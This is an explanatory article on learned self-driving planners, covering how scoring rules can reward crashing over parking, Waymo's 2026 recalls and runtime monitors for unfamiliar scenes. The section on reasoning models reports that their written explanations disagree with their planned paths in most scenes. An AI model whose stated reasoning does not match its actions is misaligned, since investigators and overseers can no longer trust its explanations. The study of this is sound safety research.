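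Suppose a car earns 1 point for each metre of progress and loses 1,000 for a crash. Crashing halfway through a 10-kilometre trip earns 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000 points, while staying parked earns none. If the designers raise the penalty to 20,000, the same crash scores −15,000, which is worse than parking. But a car that crashes once every 30 kilometres still outscores a parked one. Knox and colleagues calculated the distance between crashes at which driving and parking score the same for nine published scoring systems. Under all nine, a car could crash at least as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score no worse than a parked car.

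One of the nine scores was for a racing game, and all came from research published in 2021 or earlier, so they are not evidence of what companies use now. The designers also had a practical reason for small penalties. An untrained planner crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is too large, the planner may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the planner improves.

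Training does not teach a planner to protect anything that its score omits. If a score includes progress but not comfort, the car may accelerate and brake harshly. Designers often add points for good habits, as in at least 13 of the 19 publications in the review, but a habit that is usually good can be wrong in some situations. One score penalised lane changes, which would make a car less likely to move away from an erratic driver.

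Da Col and colleagues had to correct an omission of this kind in their teacher's training. The simulator's original score gave points for reaching the goal and deducted them for collisions and leaving the road. It gave none for partial progress, which favoured fast driving even though speed was not part of the score. The team added points for progress along the route, regardless of speed. *PerlAD* (2026), which presents another training method, tested a score with only a distance term. That score produced poor driving in closed-loop tests because it neglected other constraints. The method's full score also counts collisions, lane-keeping and progress.

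A score can also measure the right things over the wrong stretch of driving. Zhu and colleagues first trained their planner conventionally, by scoring each complete predicted path. That score rose from 0.698 to 0.809 in open-loop tests, which rate the planned path without letting the car drive it. In closed-loop tests, however, the success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and collisions rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The car follows only the first part of each path before it replans, and small speed errors there barely affected the score. If each first part adds 0.2 metres a second of excess speed, the car is going 2 metres a second too fast after ten replans.

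The remedy was to score the drive that results when the car repeatedly follows only the first part of its plan and then replans. The planner also earned a reward for keeping its first change of speed close to the human range. The success rate rose to 95.2%, with all tests run in simulation.

### Goals that clash

*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) warns that combining safety, comfort, efficiency and compliance into one number biases what a planner learns. A single score can also rise while one of them gets worse. When Da Col and colleagues raised TransFuser's overall score, its at-fault collisions rose from 10.2% to 23.4%. The researchers could see that trade-off in their results, but a conflict that appears only in an untried situation is harder to find.

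Suppose a planner has learned to give way to pedestrians and to keep tram tracks clear, and it behaves correctly when engineers test it at pedestrian crossings and at tram lines. Later, while the car is crossing tram tracks, a pedestrian steps off the kerb just beyond them. The car can either stop for the pedestrian, with its rear end blocking the tram, or clear the tracks by driving at the pedestrian.

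When two goals conflict in a hand-written planner, an engineer can look up which rule takes priority, even if nobody considered that situation. In a learned planner, the outcome depends on how training happened to balance the goals, and that balance may change with a pedestrian's distance or a tram's speed. Testing every combination is impractical because twenty requirements make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each can clash in some street layouts but not in others.

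*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset and test of rare driving scenes, multiplies its scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road by a weighted sum of progress, comfort and similarity to human driving. If the collision score is zero, the total is zero, so a planner can't make up for a collision with more progress. But this rule doesn't settle what to do when two safety goals conflict, as they do on the tram tracks. A similar conflict arises on a flooded road with fast traffic, where the choice is between driving into water and stopping where another car may hit you.

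Hand-written software has such clashes too. Uber's one-second delay was a reasonable precaution against false alarms, but in Tempe it postponed braking for a real hazard.

### When the tyres cannot follow the plan

Even a good plan is limited by the tyres' grip. The controller can correct the car's course, but the tyres cannot produce more force than the road surface allows. The car's maximum acceleration in any direction is roughly μg, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared and μ, the friction coefficient, measures the grip between the tyres and the road. The table uses typical values of μ.

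| Surface | μ | Braking distance from 54 km/h | Highest speed round a bend of 30 m radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.8 | 14 m | 55 km/h |
| Wet asphalt | 0.5 | 23 m | 44 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 115 m | 20 km/h |

A planner trained mostly on dry roads might take this bend at 40 km/h, which is comfortable on asphalt but too fast on ice. The car runs wide, and the controller steers more. Once the front tyres are sliding, a larger steering angle no longer turns the car more sharply. Braking also uses some of the grip needed for turning. On the wet surface, where the limit is 4.9 metres per second squared, a car that brakes at 4 has only about 2.8 left for turning. Deep water can be worse, because at speed it lifts the tyres off the road and leaves almost no grip.

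Anti-lock brakes and stability control help the tyres use the available grip but can't add any. The planner may also get no warning of low grip, since thin ice can look like wet asphalt and a car measures grip mainly by using it.

A slide then puts the planner in situations its recordings hardly cover, so copying errors compound as well. When the rear of a car slides, a small deviation grows unless the driver corrects it, which makes the car an unstable system. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for unstable systems in general, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth of errors. Widely spread examples of recovery would help here too, but recordings of ordinary traffic contain few skids.

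### One network or separate modules?

Developers disagree about which overall design handles these problems best. *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) says that a chain of separate modules makes it clear which part failed. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash moment by moment because Uber's software produced an explicit label and forecast at each step.

The drawbacks of a modular system are that modules lose information when they condense sensor data into lists, errors pass from one module to the next, and hand-made interfaces prevent engineers from training the whole system for better driving. Uber's tracker lost information in this way when it discarded its record of Elaine Herzberg's past movement.

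An end-to-end model does not have to pass all its information through such a list, so training can keep any detail that helps the car drive. It can also keep one that only appears to help, like the acceleration reading in Toyota's planner. Tang and colleagues add that end-to-end models recognise patterns well but lack the common sense to handle rare cases outside their training data.

Separate modules can contain hidden assumptions too. Zhu and colleagues moved a published camera-based detector to a car with five cameras, and gave it the correct camera positions and inputs in the right format. It scored only 0.041 for detecting vehicles, where 1 is perfect, because it had learned to rely on the original cameras' height and the time between their pictures. After the researchers corrected for differences like these, it scored 0.420 without retraining. Another detector calculated speed by dividing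 a change in position by the time between pictures. A position error of 5 centimetres therefore produced a speed error of 0.1 metres a second when pictures were half a second apart, but 0.5 metres a second when they were a tenth of a second apart.

The main developers' designs range from Tesla's single network to Waymo's jointly trained model with a separate checking layer. Waymo has also built a research model, EMMA, on Google's Gemini. According to Tang and colleagues, EMMA represents object positions, paths and road layouts as text.

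Wayve, a British company, builds its driving software around end-to-end learning. Its GAIA-1 model generates artificial driving scenes, and Tang and colleagues list it among the tools that can create rare hazards for training and testing. Nvidia, the chipmaker, develops the Alpamayo family of models, which output their reasoning in words along with a planned path. Nvidia's researchers, writing with Da Col and colleagues, accept that compounding errors can take an end-to-end model outside its training data. They add that nobody has yet shown practical reinforcement learning for such models at the scale that better-than-human driving would require.

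The two designs overlap. Some end-to-end research models, such as UniAD, still produce internal object tracks and forecasts that engineers can inspect. The companies' driving records cannot show which design is better, because their cars also differ in sensors, service areas and whether a human supervises. Compounding error, false cues and faulty scores can affect any planner that learns, whether it receives camera images or a list of objects. The choice of design matters more for how easily engineers can find a fault and where they can add a check.

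### Driving models that reason in words

Driving data contains few examples of rare scenes for a planner to imitate, so several developers have turned to models that also learned from large amounts of text and pictures. Such a model writes a short explanation of the scene and the planned manoeuvre, then outputs a path. Developers hope that general knowledge about roadworks will help the model drive through roadworks unlike any in its driving data.

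Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested whether the path a model plans matches the reasoning it states. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 real nine-second scenes from south-west Germany, recorded with six cameras over two years. The scenes include road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. The researchers kept 400 for testing. Each model received the car's past motion, an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right" and one or more camera images, and planned the car's path for the next five seconds.

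The researchers used a small language model to extract four actions from each explanation, one each for steering and acceleration in the first three seconds and in the last two, and compared them with the planned path. They also scored each path from 0 to 10 for similarity to reference paths. A path like the expert driver's scores 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores 7, a reasonable path that ignores the instruction scores 4, and a crash scores 0, with small deductions for discomfort. Finally, they discarded each model's path and had simple vehicle software carry out the actions in the model's explanation.

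| Model | Scenes where all four actions match | Score of the model's own path | Score when software follows the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50.3% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 43.5% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| OneVL | 39.1% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.9% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33.4% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.7% | 3.57 | 3.89 |
| AutoVLA | 28.6% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
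| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.7% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

The models' stated actions and planned paths disagreed in 50% to 97% of the scenes, depending on the model. In one case, a model's text output described the right side of its lane as closed and included a plan to slow down and steer slightly left, but its planned path continued straight ahead at the same speed. This measure is strict because all four actions must match, and individual actions agreed more often. Alpamayo 2's path, for example, matched 56% of its stated actions on average.

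For eight of the ten models, following the model's explanation gave a better result than following its own path. For the two Alpamayo models, which were also the best planners, the path gave the better result.

Wagner and colleagues then removed the written reasoning from the four models built for driving. Three improved slightly and one got slightly worse. With both Alpamayo models, they also randomized the reasoning until it was nonsense, and the planned paths got only moderately worse. The planned path seems to depend mostly on the images and past motion, and only a little on the written reasoning.

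A model's written reasoning usually describes a better action than the one the model chose, and Wagner and colleagues conclude from this that the reasoning is more trustworthy for auditing than people assume. The finding is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a planner that follows its written reasoning. But the reasoning is poor evidence for an investigator who wants to know why a car did something, because that requires an explanation that matches what the car did.

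The study's tests were open-loop, so other traffic did not react, and the path score correlated only moderately with closed-loop scores (0.59, where 1 is a perfect match). Four spoken actions are also a crude way to steer. The expert's own driving scored only 5.93 when the researchers reduced it to those actions. They report that reasoning models handle rare scenes better than ordinary end-to-end models. This holds for OneVL and both Alpamayo models, but AutoVLA scored below two of the three models without reasoning.

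Explanations may help a model more in training than while driving. Huang and colleagues, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the self-driving company Motional, collected 20,000 rare scenes and labelled them with descriptions, reasons for the driver's decision and the likely results of alternatives. Adding these labels to a model's training raised its planning score from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100, even though the model wrote nothing while planning. These tests were open-loop too. An AI model also drafted the reasons knowing what the driver did next, so some may be hindsight.

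Huang and colleagues also trained a version that wrote out its decision and reasons before each plan. It scored 70.23, against 70.91 for a comparable model that planned without writing. On the same graphics processor, it took 1.7 seconds for each plan instead of 0.2, and a car at 54 km/h travels about 26 metres in that time instead of 3.

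## What have robotaxis done on flooded roads, in closed lanes and at police signals?

In 2026 Waymo filed four recalls over cars that kept driving when they should have stopped or stayed out. One concerns flooded roads, two concern closed freeway lanes, and one concerns junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. Waymo rarely takes cars to a garage for such a recall, because it owns them and can install new software or change where they may drive. It reports the defect and the remedy to NHTSA.

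In some incidents, the software did not recognise the hazard. In others, it recognised the hazard but the planner chose the wrong action. The company's operating limits can also be at fault, if they let a car drive in places it cannot yet handle. These faults need different repairs. Better recognition of closure signs, for example, would not help a car that recognises a sign but still drives past it.

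| Incident in 2026 | Recognition | Choice of action | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, 20 April | Worked: the car detected the water | Failed: it slowed but did not stop | Too wide: Waymo narrowed them the same day |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | Failed: the cars missed the closure signs | Followed from the missed signs | Too wide: the closures were planned in advance |
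| Closed lanes in the Bay Area, 18 May | Failed in some or all cases, or not at all | May have failed: other hazards took priority | Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day |
| Closed freeway lanes, 1 October to 9 November | Failed | Failed | Waymo later paused all freeway trips |
| Police hand signals | Worked until something hid the officer | Failed: the car stopped, then moved off | Waymo changed the software instead |

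### Flood water on a 40 mph road

On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not safely cross, where the speed limit was 40 mph. Waymo reported in its recall filing with NHTSA that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". According to the filing, the defect is that on faster roads the car may slow for such water but not stop.

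The brakes could probably have stopped the car before it reached the water. On wet asphalt, a car needs about 33 metres to stop from 40 mph, and less from a lower speed. The filing doesn't give the distance at which the car detected the water, but the car had time to slow down.

A self-driving car cannot easily tell how deep water is, because its cameras and lidar detect the surface of muddy water but not the road beneath it. The planner therefore has to act on the probability that the water is impassable. If driving into impassable water is 1,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop whenever that probability is above 1 in 1,000. Stopping is riskier on a fast road, so driving in might be only 50 times as bad there, which would raise the threshold to just 2%. Slowing down and carrying on is right for a puddle but a poor compromise for a flood, because the car still ends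 up in the water.

Waymo left the cause field of the form blank, so outsiders can only guess why the planner made that choice. It may have learned to do so from recordings of human driving, which contain many drivers who slow down for standing water and few who turn back from a flood. Or engineers may have set the threshold for stopping too high. A bystander couldn't tell these faults apart, but they would need different repairs.

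As an interim remedy, on the day of the incident, Waymo kept its cars off fast roads at more of the times and places where flooding was likely. It did this with weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps, without changing how the cars respond to water. Waymo called these restrictions "additional", which suggests that it already had some flood limits and that they were too loose.

Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) is quick and can be done without understanding the planner's mistake, but it works only if the company can predict where the water will be. A burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, when weather controls wouldn't keep cars away, and a car that met that water might still drive in. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days after the incident, and the company filed it on 6 May while still developing the final remedy. In its acknowledgement, NHTSA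 told Waymo to file an amended report describing that remedy.

### Thirteen closed-lane entries in the spring

The trouble with closed freeway lanes lasted much longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the spring incidents. For the autumn, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes from the filing for a second recall, 26E086.

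| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| 20 April | A Waymo safety committee begins to review the entries; it restricts freeway driving until new measures are in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
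| 16 June | Waymo begins to install new software |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to keep cars away from closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter freeway lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 18 November | Waymo pauses freeway trips across the United States |
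| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086 |

Waymo states that the cars that entered closed ramps in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. The company had also failed to prepare for the closures. Road authorities had planned them in advance, so Waymo could in principle have removed the ramps from the cars' maps before any car got there. Its response partly took this approach, with what the filing calls "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

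That did not prevent the Bay Area entries a month later, when the cars faced a different layout. Cones closed the adjacent lane, and seven cars drove between them into lanes with active construction. Software that looks only for physical obstacles would detect several metres of clear road between cones. Drivers know not to use the gap only because they have learned the convention about what cones mean. Occupancy prediction, which helps a car avoid a sofa it cannot identify, would not help here.

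According to the filing, Waymo's cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If a car did recognise the zone and entered anyway, the fault was in how its planner weighed avoiding those hazards against staying out of the zone. For example, if traffic ahead brakes hard and the lane beyond the cones is empty, a planner that gives a lot of weight to keeping the car away from other vehicles, and too little to staying out of a closed lane, will steer into the empty one. That would be the right choice if the alternative were a certain crash, so the correct balance is hard to define.

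Passenger Elliot Slade's account of a Waymo ride on Highway 101 fits this explanation better than a simple failure to notice cones. According to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, Slade said the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove into the construction zone and sped up. A highway patrol car followed, with officers shouting at the Waymo to stop. In a post quoted by SFist (2026), Slade wrote that the car "blasted through cones" and swerved around trucks. The filing doesn't identify individual rides, and a passenger cannot know how the planner chose its path. But the attempt to merge first suggests that the car was trying to get around something.

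Safety researcher Koopman points out in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the filing shows Slade's widely shared ride was not an isolated case. Koopman counts this as the third problem on which a quick fix by Waymo failed, and notes that the company took no apparent action right after the first Phoenix entry. Waymo said at the time, in a statement SFist also quotes, that it had paused freeway trips to "integrate recent technical learnings into our software" and expected to resume them soon.

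### What the June software changed

In the first version of its recall filing with NHTSA, dated 17 June, Waymo promised only software improvements and "additional operational protocols". The amended version of 2 July lists these changes, which cover each type of failure. The new software is better at identifying freeway construction zones (recognition) and gives them a higher priority relative to other hazards (choice of action). Waymo also changed its procedures to better identify planned construction zones and keep cars out of them (operating limits).

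The software also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. This is a sensible precaution because the car can take it without being sure. On dry asphalt a car needs about 54 metres to stop from 65 mph but only 8 metres from 25 mph, and at the lower speed it carries about one-seventh of the energy into any collision. If the lane is actually open, the car loses some time and may annoy the drivers behind it, and a slow car on a fast freeway is also a hazard.

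Two more changes deal with what happens after a car has entered a construction zone. The car responds better to emergency vehicles when it may be in such a zone, which is relevant to a ride like Slade's. Waymo also enabled more remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice. Both changes suggest that Waymo expected its cars to sometimes miss construction zones again, and they limit the harm when that happens. All of Waymo's driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

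### Eleven more entries in the autumn

Despite the June software, Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, roughly one every four or five days. Wilkins quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again combines recognizing a closed lane with choosing how to respond.

On 6 November Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". On 9 November, according to recall documents reported by Rivers, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, so the update had not prevented such entries. The passage Wilkins quotes also puts this a few days after the update, though some accounts date it to 5 November, before the update.

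The effect of the June software is harder to judge. Waymo reported 13 entries in April and May and 11 in October and November, but the fleet grew between those periods. The June recall covered 3,871 cars, all with the fifth-generation system, and the November recall covered 4,488 cars with the fifth- or sixth-generation system. A comparison would also need the number of freeway miles driven and closures passed correctly. If the cars passed ten times as many closures in the autumn as in the spring, 11 entries would be a large improvement.

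California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed its ban on driverless freeway trips without such a comparison. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson, told reporters that the trips posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones with workers and equipment in them. The ban applied only to California. Waymo's national pause a week later was voluntary, and it also serves as the interim remedy for recall 26E086, as the weather limits did for the flood recall. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

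### The police roadblock

In another incident that contributed to the ban, a Waymo car tried to overtake a highway patrol rolling roadblock, in which a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Rivers writes that the Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

No sign or cone closes the road during a rolling roadblock, and the manoeuvre is rare enough to confuse human drivers too. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes being puzzled on first meeting one but staying behind the police car, because an officer weaving across the road with lights flashing clearly doesn't want to be passed. Hogan argues that much of driving is social behaviour like this, which the written rules don't cover.

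An engineer could quickly write the rule "Never overtake a police car that is using its lights and weaving across lanes", so the argument, though strong, does not show that the car needs human social understanding. The difficulty is knowing beforehand that the rule is needed, and nobody has written rules for many other improvised situations. Hogan doubts that the car would have hit anything, since Waymo's cars are good at avoiding collisions. The greater danger is to people further along the road, who may walk out to clear debris because they believe the police have stopped all the traffic.

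### How much comfort is there in "no collisions"?

Waymo's main reply on the closed-lane entries is that none caused a collision or injury. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports this for the spring entries, and Claims Journal does for the autumn ones. The two filings together cover 24 entries without harm. This is real evidence, because if a quarter of such entries led to a collision, the chance of 24 in a row without one would be about 1 in 1,000.

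A smaller risk could still have gone undetected. If one entry in ten led to a collision, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing 24 entries without one. A one-in-ten risk per entry would be unacceptable in a construction zone, where a collision could involve people on foot. The calculation treats the entries as independent, but several happened on the same day, perhaps in the same place and with the same number of workers nearby.

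A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Wilkins called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and, citing company data, said Waymo is making roads safer. That claim is based on overall crash rates, which mostly reflect ordinary driving, so a fleet can have fewer crashes than human drivers and still handle closed lanes worse than they do.

### Police hand signals

The other November recall followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car stopped at a junction as an officer had directed, then moved off after something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

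The car recognised the officer and initially did the right thing, so better detection or a larger set of known gestures would not have been enough. It also had to keep obeying an instruction it could no longer see. A red light stays on for as long as drivers must wait, but an officer may raise a hand for two seconds and expect traffic to wait for a minute. If a bus then passes between the officer and the car, a planner that depends too heavily on the current view no longer has the information it needs to keep waiting. Uber's software made a related error in Tempe, when it discarded its earlier data on Elaine Herzberg's movement.

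A simple fix is to store the instruction and hold the car until the officer waves it on. But the car might then wait indefinitely after the officer has left, so developers must also decide when the instruction expires. They could let the car go once it has a clear view of the junction with no officer there, or at a green light after a certain delay, but either rule will be wrong in some situations. The cars in the school-bus recall also stopped correctly but set off too soon.

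Hogan raises other questions that a better memory would not settle. The person waving cars through a red light may not be a police officer, or an officer may direct a robotaxi down a detour that leads onto a freeway, where it is not allowed to drive. Obeying the officer would then follow the behavioural specification but violate the ODD, so someone has to decide in advance which takes priority.

### Tesla's supervised system in poor visibility and at red lights

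Systems designed differently from Waymo's have had similar failures. Tesla's driver-supervised system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), relies on cameras and has no lidar. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes in which the system was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall.

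NHTSA's investigation covers both recognition and operating limits. A camera facing a low sun may miss a pedestrian, while lidar is less vulnerable to glare because it supplies its own light. NHTSA is also examining whether Tesla's software can detect when its cameras have become unreliable and warn the driver in time. A system that could do this reliably could hand over control or slow down before the danger became acute, so it would not need to see through the glare.

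NHTSA opened a second investigation in October 2025, when it had 58 reports. The investigation covers about 2.9 million Teslas and concerns traffic violations with the system in use, including driving through red lights and into oncoming lanes. Neither investigation is itself a finding that the system is defective.

The reports cannot be compared directly with Waymo's filings. When a supervised car starts to run a red light, an attentive driver brakes, and the error may never be reported to a regulator. A crash requires both the software and the driver to fail. But Tesla's system runs in millions of privately owned cars on nearly every kind of road, so it has many more chances to encounter an unusual road.

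### Why many cars make the same mistake

Several of the red-light reports about Tesla came from one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla acted to correct the problem there. Such repetition is to be expected, because cars with identical model weights, maps and sensors respond in nearly the same way to nearly identical scenes. Other examples are the two Waymo cars that hit the same towed pickup in 2023 and the seven cars that entered closed lanes on 18 May.

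Shared software can make errors happen together without changing their average number. Suppose 20 human drivers pass a confusing lane closure, and each independently has a 5% chance of misreading it. On average one driver misreads it, and the chance that seven or more do is about 1 in 29,000. Now suppose 20 cars with the same software pass it, and the software has a 5% chance of misreading it. The average is still one car, but there is a 5% chance that all 20 misread the closure and a 95% chance that none do.

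Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. Each car arrives in slightly different light and traffic, and a small difference can change a planner's choice. Shared maps and closure information tend to make the cars behave more alike, because a planned closure that is missing from a map is missing for every car that uses that map.

Cars in a fleet share software, so seven incident entries in one day may be one fault seen seven times. They are weaker evidence of many separate faults than seven entries in different circumstances would be. But they better show how dangerous a single fault can be, because a mistake that would affect one human driver can put a whole string of vehicles into the same construction zone. One good update also corrects every car in the fleet, whereas each human driver has to learn separately.

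It also makes the first incident unusually informative, because other cars will probably do the same if they meet the same scene. The company can often close that road on the map before they do. A single event can look like a fluke, though, and an operator that withdrew its cars after every odd event could hardly run a service. Waymo tightened its limits the same day after the flood, but its safety committee began its review nine days after the first Phoenix entry, by which time five more cars had driven past the closure signs.

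## Can a car tell when it is outside what it was trained for?

A self-driving car can check fairly reliably whether it is inside its operational design domain (ODD), because it can measure conditions such as rain, speed and location. Checking whether a scene resembles the data its models learned from is much harder, and the best published detectors still miss many failures and raise many false alarms. The two checks need separate monitors because a car can be well inside its ODD and still meet a scene its training did not cover.

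### Checking the operating limits

An ODD monitor compares measurements with written limits. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that most of these monitors are sets of rules, which engineers can verify and certify. Their example is a system that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. Its ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against fixed ranges, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees either way.

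Rules for detecting when a vehicle has left its design limits work only if it measures conditions correctly. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out what an automated truck must do to pose no unreasonable risk when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed to drive in. The truck must measure each condition correctly, recognise when the measurements show that it has left the ODD, and then respond. A truck that fails to recognise heavy snow will keep driving in weather it was not designed for, so the paper suggests tracking how often trucks in service miss snowfall.

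A car that leaves its ODD unnoticed may keep driving normally for a while. But if something then breaks, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), nobody can be sure the car can still bring itself to a safe stop. A car near a limit may also cross it repeatedly. Engineers can stop the software from switching back and forth by setting two thresholds. For example, the car could count as outside when visibility falls below 100 metres and as inside again only when it rises above 150.

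Crossing a limit can also make the car's current position unsafe. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* uses the German rule of thumb that the gap to the vehicle ahead, in metres, should be half the speed in kilometres per hour, which is 50 metres at 100 km/h. If it starts to rain, that gap may be too short, and the car cannot lengthen it instantly. The software therefore has to work out whether the car could still stop if the vehicle ahead braked hard, and how long it will take to restore a safe gap. Acting early helps, and *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that restrict the car's driving as it approaches a limit.

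### The network's own domain

Even a perfect ODD monitor checks only the limits that people thought to write down. Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that these are the wrong limits for a neural network. A network works on arrays of numbers, so the conditions in which it performs well may have quite different boundaries. Fog and rain are hard for human drivers but may not be the hardest conditions for a network. In one of their examples, a widely used object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus, and an ODD is unlikely to exclude painted buildings.

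Ryan and McDermid, of the University of York, think that a more detailed ODD or more training data will at best cover a few more cases, and may create false confidence. They would rather probe the network to find out where it actually works, then build monitors for the situations where it doesn't. They say they are unsure how feasible this is.

A review from the same university, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, sorts the gaps by cause, using the example of a traffic-sign detector developed for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may not learn it from so few training images. The network may also fail to learn a sign because engineers tuned the training for the best overall score. An ODD monitor that tracks which country the car is in would flag the Chinese sign, but not a European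 sign that the network never learned.

Engineers also lack a systematic way to trace training data to an operational design domain (ODD) and back, according to *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026). Much of a dataset can fall outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images for the landing system against its limits on position and angle. Only 7,868 (about 64%) were within those limits, and the team removed the rest before training.

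### How detectors score a scene

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is based on the network's confidence in its top label, and treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. But networks are often overconfident, and the fallen sofa and the half-hidden car were both labelled vehicles with equal confidence.

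The energy score avoids this problem by using the total instead of the shares. It raises e to the power of each raw score, adds the results and takes the natural logarithm, though some papers reverse the sign. The sofa's raw scores of 4, 1 and 0.5 give 4.08, and the car's 9, 6 and 5.5 give 9.08, so a detector that flags everything below 6 would flag the sofa and accept the car. This works only if unfamiliar objects produce low raw scores, which they don't always do. The York review cites a comparison of several such scores in which none was best on every dataset and plain confidence did best overall.

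Other detectors use a network's features, the list of numbers it computes from each image before choosing a label. Engineers record the features of the training images and measure how far a new image's features lie from them. In its simplest form, the Mahalanobis distance divides each difference from the average by that feature's standard deviation, then combines the results. Suppose that, in training images of cars, feature A averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and feature B averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new object with A = 12 and B = 7 is 2 above average on both. That is 1 standard deviation for A but 4 for B, so the distance is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. The full formula also accounts for features that vary together.

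An ensemble is a set of networks that engineers train for the same task, usually from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on situations like those in the training data and to disagree elsewhere, because nothing in training made them agree there. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied this to driving plans. Each network k estimates how probable it is that an expert driver would follow plan y in scene x, written q_k(y | x). The unfamiliarity score is the variance of the logarithms:

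u(y) = Var_k [log q_k(y | x)]

If three networks give −1.8, −2.0 and −2.2, the variance is about 0.03. If they give −1, −6 and −11, it is about 17. The main drawback is that the car has to run several networks instead of one.

Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Because the network is trained only on the training images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels therefore serves as a score for how unfamiliar an image is. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) describes a collision-avoidance system that uses this kind of check to determine whether an image is similar enough to the training data for the system's prediction to be trustworthy. The method is less accurate near the edge of the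 training data, where a detector would be most useful.

These scores can all miss a scene that combines ordinary things in an odd way, such as working traffic lights on the back of a lorry. Some researchers therefore ask a vision-language model, which takes images and answers in words, whether anything is wrong with the scene. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) reports that simple prompts are unreliable. Its method has the model describe the street, the infrastructure, the movable objects and the environment separately before judging the whole scene. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) has the model check for specific problems, such as an unexpected object on the road or traffic lights that do not make sense for the junction.

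### Five thousand false alarms for each true one

Researchers usually summarise a detector with two numbers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection, often written FPR95, is the share of familiar scenes that raise an alarm when engineers set the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. The York review recommends writing requirements as a false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, because developers can't test a target like "a robust OOD detector".

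Neither number depends on how rare unfamiliar scenes are, but the detector's usefulness does. Suppose that one scene in 100,000 is truly unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. In 10 million scenes, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
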